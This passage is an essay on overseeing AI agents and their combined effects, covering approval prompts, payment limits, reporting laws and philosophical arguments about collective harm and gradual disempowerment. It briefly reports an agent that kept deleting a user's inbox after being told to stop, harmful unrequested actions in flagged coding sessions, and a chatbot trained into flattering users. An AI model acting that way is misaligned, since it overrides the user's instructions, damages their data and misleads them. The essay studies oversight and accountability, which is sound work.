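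The automated check did much better in Anthropic's test, probably because a destructive command is recognisable by itself. An excessive action often looks ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. Automation bias may also have contributed, but a person who sees only one step at a time is unlikely to notice where the steps lead.

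### What replaces approval

Existing products do not yet offer a good alternative. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automatic reviewer they have little control over.

As with trading agents, limits are most reliable when they operate outside the AI model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from a real inbox anyway and continued after being told to stop. The instruction was only text that the agent might not follow. Limits on payments can be firmer because the payment system can refuse a transaction. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a payment token that works once, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI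 agents can shop and pay*, OpenAI and Visa announced in June 2026 that ChatGPT's agents would be able to pay wherever merchants accept Visa. The companies said that users would set spending caps, choose which merchants the agent may use and decide which purchases need approval.

The first version of ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers in November 2026, requires users to approve each purchase. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that users check the items, the total and the card, then confirm with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar method. People may read these requests more carefully than programmers read commands, because each approval costs them money. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects most purchases by agents to involve a person at first. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and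 approve some purchases in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*.

Logs allow people to check afterwards what agents did. Each approval in ChatGPT Wallet creates a record that could help in a dispute, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). A company can also use logs to measure harm across many sessions. Anthropic had a model grade the damage in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work.

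Spending caps and permissions protect one user at a time. If ten million people each had an agent that sent three messages a day to shops, colleagues or public offices, and each message took 20 seconds to read, the recipients would spend about 167,000 hours a day reading them. This could happen with every user's permission and without any spending cap applying. Neither the users nor the software that checks each message would detect a problem.

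Agents probably do not affect shopping on this scale yet. More than ten million people have signed up for Meta's agent, Muse, but the delivery company DoorDash and the ride company Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express. Amazon, Delta and United Airlines ban purchases by agents, which protects them from a sudden rush of orders but also shuts out customers who would benefit from using an agent.

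### Who can see effects across providers

A provider sees only its own users. If five companies each have 40 conversations showing the same new harm, and each discards groups smaller than 50, none of them will notice it, although there are 200 cases in total. Models from different companies may well cause the same harm, because they tend to make similar mistakes, as the research on hiring software found.

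Card networks have a wider view of what agents buy. Visa identifies agents and monitors their payments for fraud, so it could count purchases by agents from several AI companies. It would not see messages, free bookings or the reasons for a purchase. Shops can count the orders they receive from agents if the agents identify themselves. OpenAI asks shops to recognise a method of signing requests that would make this possible. No one combines these counts with what the AI companies know. The Bank of England has raised a similar question about trading agents.

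Reporting duties mostly concern single serious incidents. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. The EU's voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it mainly concerns catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A slight loss of judgement among 76,000 people a day would probably not count as an incident under either law.

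Another Californian law, SB 243, comes closer to measuring a total. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots, which people use for social contact, must report every year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The figure is easy to compare from year to year, but a rise could mean either that more users are in distress or that the chatbot has become better at recognising distress.

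Outside researchers have few rights to check the companies' figures. The data-access rules of the Digital Services Act cover an AI assistant only to the extent that it counts as a very large online platform or search engine. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it. But testing a model without its users can't establish the rates that Sharma and colleagues measured, because those depend on what people ask as well as on how the model answers.

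Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that other companies could repeat the study. If every large provider applied them to a random sample of its conversations, a regulator could compare the rates and estimate a total without seeing any conversation. An independent auditor would have to draw the samples and check some of the ratings, because each company would otherwise be evaluating itself. The companies would also have to agree on how to handle privacy, and users might reasonably object to an outsider reading even a few of their chats.

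## Arguments for and against human control of total effects

Even if a regulator could compare how often different AI assistants harm their users, it would still have to decide whether to act on the figures. Advocates of human control think people should be able to act on any large combined effect of software's decisions without having to approve each one. Their arguments are about who may make public choices, whether people can still undo a loss, and who is responsible for harm when each decision that contributed to it was trivial.

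### Who may decide a total

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm with the example of a face recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. Each person it treats unfairly suffers individual harm, and these harms add up to collective harm for the group. Societal harm is damage to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people the system never scanned.

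European law relies mainly on individuals to challenge such systems, and Smuha gives reasons why they often don't. People may not know that software harmed them. The harm to each person may be too small to justify a lawsuit, or people may have consented in return for some benefit. For example, a driver whose navigation app saves five minutes by routing through a village has no reason to complain, and the villagers have not agreed to the app's terms.

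Smuha takes environmental law as a model because it protects a shared interest without requiring an individual victim. Before using a system that could affect democracy or the rule of law, an authority would have to assess those effects, publish the assessment and invite comments. A public agency would track the effects afterwards, much as the European Environment Agency reports on the environment. Anyone could challenge a public decision in court if the authority had skipped these steps, even without showing personal harm.

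Smuha's other examples are voter manipulation and official decisions, but the reasoning extends to hiring. If ten employers screen applicants with the same model and cutoff, a qualified person who falls below the cutoff gets no interview at any of them. Each employer is entitled to choose its own staff, but no employer, voter or official chose to shut anyone out of all ten. On this view, the result is a public matter, and someone the public can question and replace should decide whether to allow it.

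Critics can answer that labour markets have always produced results that nobody chose, just as Ithaca's travellers lost their trains without voting on it. But when employers share software, one vendor may set the hiring cutoff for many of them, and it answers to those employers, not the applicants. The argument for human control is therefore strong in the case of a dominant vendor. It is weaker for ordinary rush-hour traffic, which no company decides, so the case for limiting traffic has to rest on the damage it does.

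### Losses that nobody notices in time

An answerable official can correct a mistake only while correction is still possible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, deepfakes have ruined public debate, criminals have broken into household devices, surveillance has spread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack on power grids on three continents then leads to blackouts, market crashes, unrest and wars, and society is already too weakened to recover.

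*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how human influence could decline without an attack by AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms therefore need people as staff and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, that need shrinks. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

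Each step can look harmless, for example when a firm hands one department's work to software because its competitors already have. People may grow richer while their influence falls, so economic growth could hide this loss. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the loss could become effectively irreversible, since those who objected would no longer have the economic or political power to undo it. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

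Both works reason from mechanisms, so neither shows that such a decline has happened anywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast so far, so the weaker step in their argument is probably the next one, from capable software to institutions that stop responding to people. Voters could tax AI profits and share out the proceeds while they still have the power to do so.

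The argument from reversibility holds even if the catastrophe is unlikely. A seller can correct a wrong price the next day, but people who have lost the power to object cannot use that power to get it back. For losses of this kind, setting a limit early is much better than trying to correct them afterwards.

### Whether a trivial share of the harm counts

A company can also reply that its own software changed almost nothing. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tested this excuse with an imaginary case. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably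 worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and argues that they act just as wrongly as they used to.

He offers two explanations. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer still causes as much suffering as before, spread over a thousand people. Readers who reject this idea can say instead that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes the suffering. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what makes someone a member of such a group if their act makes no difference to the harm. One answer is that members intend to contribute to a joint project. Drivers have no such project, and neither do petrol stations whose pricing programs react to one another.

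McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, gives an explanation that does not rely on a group. He assumes that each shock is barely noticeable and varies who receives the shocks. In every row of the table, a thousand people each give a thousand shocks.

| Case | Victims per person | Shocks each victim receives in total |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Torturers | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harmless Torturers | 1,000, the same for everyone | 1,000 |
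| Contributors | 500, shared with 249 others | 500 |
| Inflictors | 1,000, different for everyone | 1 |

Each Inflictor causes as much pain in total as each Harmless Torturer, but McMahan thinks the Inflictors' acts are less wrong, because how wrong an act is depends partly on how badly off its victims end up, and each of the Inflictors' victims feels only a slight annoyance. Similarly, in the hiring example, ten independent models and one shared model both produce a million wrong rejections, but only the shared model wrongly rejects the same person ten times. On McMahan's view, this makes each of its rejections more serious.

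McMahan thinks it matters that a torturer knowingly adds to great suffering, but not whether the rest of that suffering comes from collaborators, strangers or insect bites. Employers that share a vendor rarely know how many others have rejected the same person. If the total were published, they could no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

Other philosophers look for the answer in probabilities. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk below one in a million. If there were a hundred reactors with a hundred components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the engineers would run that risk 10,000 times a day, and a catastrophe would happen about once every hundred days.

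Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, applies similar reasoning to harm that starts at a threshold. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who does not know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so each purchase carries an expected harm of one chicken's suffering. Likewise, if one automated decision in 1,000 triggers 1,000 units of harm, each decision carries an expected harm of 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 unit. The expected harms of a million decisions then add up to a million units, which equals the harm they cause, so all of it can be attributed to individual decisions.

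Kagan denies that the Harmless Torturers are possible as Parfit describes them. If somebody asked a victim after each switch whether it hurt, the answer would be "no" at the beginning and "yes" at the end. The answer must change somewhere, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference.

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, objects that calculations of expected harm often give a different result. If one car journey pushes emissions past a harmful threshold, other people's journeys would have done so an instant later anyway, so the chance that this journey matters is extremely small. The expected harm may then be too small to make it wrong even to drive a large car for fun every Sunday. If it is large enough to make that wrong, it also makes it wrong for someone who hardly ever drives to make one trip to go hiking, because a single journey by either driver can produce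 the same emissions.

The same action by a car charger's owner can cause very different expected harm, depending on how many other chargers are running on the same power line. Suppose the line fails when 1,000 chargers run at once, causing 1,000 units of harm. If about 600 others are running, give or take 20, one more charger is practically certain to make no difference. If about 995 others are running, again give or take 20, one more has a 2% chance of causing the failure, so its expected harm is about 20 units.

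Kagan accepts that knowledge can change the verdict. A customer who knew that 66 other people would buy a chicken that day could buy one without causing an extra order, since 67 is not a multiple of 25. A company that knew the total precisely could therefore often show that its share made no difference, even though on McMahan's account the same knowledge would count against it.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion is wrong. Nefsky does not want to excuse individuals either, and argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) that an act can help bring about a result even if it does not by itself make the difference between one outcome and another. In Parfit's example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand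 thirsty men. Each pint gives every man only a thousandth of a pint, but without such contributions nobody would drink.

Automation often removes the difficulty of assigning responsibility when each contribution is tiny, because a single company makes a very large number of the decisions. A vendor whose model rejects 100,000 qualified people can be held responsible without a theory of tiny contributions, like a torturer in Parfit's Bad Old Days, who turned the switch a thousand times himself. The difficulty returns when thousands of small companies each add a little. A limit on the total then works better than blame, and it avoids Nefsky's dilemma because a regulator can restrict heavy users without forbidding occasional ones.

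### Whether people can judge totals well enough

Opponents can accept that somebody is responsible for a total and still doubt that people would manage it well. The Army Corps of Engineers took 23 years to replace its loosest wetland permit, and Australia's Ombudsman accepted Robodebt's calculations after officials had misled the office. Kasirzadeh raises a version of this objection against her own theory, that tracking the combined effect of many small disruptions may be impractical or impossible. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with thresholds and early warning signals. She does not show that such monitoring is feasible, and she leaves open which signals would reveal that a threshold is near.

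People have measured total effects successfully in several cases. Electricity companies can meter the load on a line, and investigators can use random samples to estimate the number of wrongful insurance denials or the area of lost wetland. For abstract interests such as the rule of law, Smuha suggests scoring more concrete parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index, although people may disagree about which parts to include. The speed of automated decisions matters less if people set the limit beforehand, as they do for stock exchange halts. Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight would also require an agency to prove in advance that its human checks work.

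Whether people can judge a total in time is a factual question, and the answer varies by case. Researchers can compare when routine measurement would have revealed a harm with when it became too late to repair that harm. An audit of Robodebt in late 2016 would have come about three years before the government stopped averaging incomes. Nobody knows either date for the changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

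### Whether software should coordinate instead

In the Alberta experiment, central scheduling of chargers prevented the surge caused by small payments for charging at night. Software can quickly compare thousands of departure times, which no committee could do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains too, so firms that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind. If AI does become better at these decisions, human control could make total effects worse as well as slower to adjust.

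But people set the charging software's goal and limits. Pursuing a goal more effectively helps only if the goal is sound, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may also follow bad incentives more effectively than people do. OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT's training, which led the chatbot to flatter users.

Experiments can show whether people or software more reliably keep a total within a given limit, and software is usually more reliable for fast technical tasks. But setting the limit involves value judgments that experiments cannot settle, such as whether drivers should lose three minutes to keep a village quiet. Software could predict how residents and drivers would vote, but a prediction would not make anyone accountable for the choice.

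### Power over the total

Whoever can cap a total has power over everyone who contributes to it, so an agency built to watch for slow dangers could become one itself. A government that can limit hostile political posts may decide that its critics are the hostile ones. Measuring a total also requires data, and Kasirzadeh's own scenario includes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

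Defenders of human control can answer by proposing to divide the power. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data on emerging risks, with centralised control only for the most advanced AI. The procedural rights Smuha proposes would let outsiders inspect and challenge what public authorities do. The bodies that measure total effects often need only counts, such as the number of applicants whom every tool rejects, rather than a file on each person.

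The drawback of dividing power is that the body that knows the total may be unable to change it, as is the case for the US Fish and Wildlife Service with wetlands. A workable arrangement would require the body that can change the total to respond publicly to the figures within a fixed time.

Leaving total effects uncontrolled does not keep power dispersed either, because a dominant vendor or platform already holds much of it. Historians and political scientists can study how often regulators abuse the power to control total effects. People who agree on that record may still disagree about whether an unaccountable company is worse than an overreaching government. Their disagreement is mostly about values, and it is sharpest over speech, where a wrong limit can also silence the people who would complain about it.

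### Skills that overseers lose

Human control could also become ineffective because overseers no longer know enough to exercise it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this loss of knowledge can begin before a task is automated. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over the task, they have less reason to invest in learning it. Fewer people can then do it, which makes automation more likely and more necessary.

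Some early evidence from medicine suggests that doctors lose skill after AI is introduced. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in about 22% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. It also concerns single examinations, whereas someone overseeing a total mainly needs to understand samples, error rates and limits.

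Overseeing total effects still requires people who can judge individual cases. A random-sample audit of insurance denials is useless if the auditing doctors cannot tell a good claim from a bad one. But the audit can preserve that skill, because it makes doctors decide without seeing the software's answer. An audit of the size calculated for Cigna would give ten doctors about 30 hours of practice each. An employer could also add files with known errors to the audit and record how many the auditors find.

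Such tests can show how much skill has been lost. Deciding who should pay to preserve a skill that daily work no longer requires is harder, because one firm bears the cost while everyone affected by a future failure benefits. Kulveit and colleagues' point about competition applies here too. A firm that trains reviewers while its rivals do not will have higher costs, so a rule that binds all of them is more likely to last.

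### What limits cost

A limit can stop useful decisions along with harmful ones, as the Dutch nitrogen ruling did. Small benefits also add up, as small harms do. Parfit argues that people should not ignore tiny benefits to very large numbers of people. A service that saves a million users ten seconds a day saves nearly 2,800 hours daily, and a regulator who counts tiny harms has to count those hours too.

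Kagan's calculation includes benefits for this reason. A decision with one expected unit of harm and 0.2 units of benefit does more harm than good. If the decision instead brings 1.5 units of benefit, stopping it makes things worse, as long as one person's benefit can outweigh another's harm.

A well-designed limit can keep most of the benefit by ruling out the least valuable uses. Suppose 1,000 decisions each cause one unit of harm and their benefits are spread evenly between zero and three units.

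| Rule | Decisions allowed | Benefit minus harm (units) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 500 |
| A complete ban | 0 | 0 |
| Only decisions worth more than the harm | about 667 | about 667 |

A fee of one unit per decision would produce the result in the third row without anyone reviewing the decisions, because only people who gain more than one unit would pay it. The managed chargers in Alberta achieved something similar by delaying the cars that could most easily wait. In practice, a regulator has to estimate the harm, and a fee favours those who can pay most easily.

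The size of the costs and benefits is a factual question, although a company that opposes a limit has a reason to exaggerate the costs. Deciding whether to add them up at all requires a value judgment. Adding them up, as the table does, implies that a thousand small conveniences are a fair exchange for one large loss. McMahan's Inflictors suggest that many people would not accept this, because a harm matters more when it falls on somebody who has already suffered greatly from the same source. A regulator who agrees would limit both the total number of rejections and how often the same applicant can be rejected, even if some employers then made slightly worse hires.
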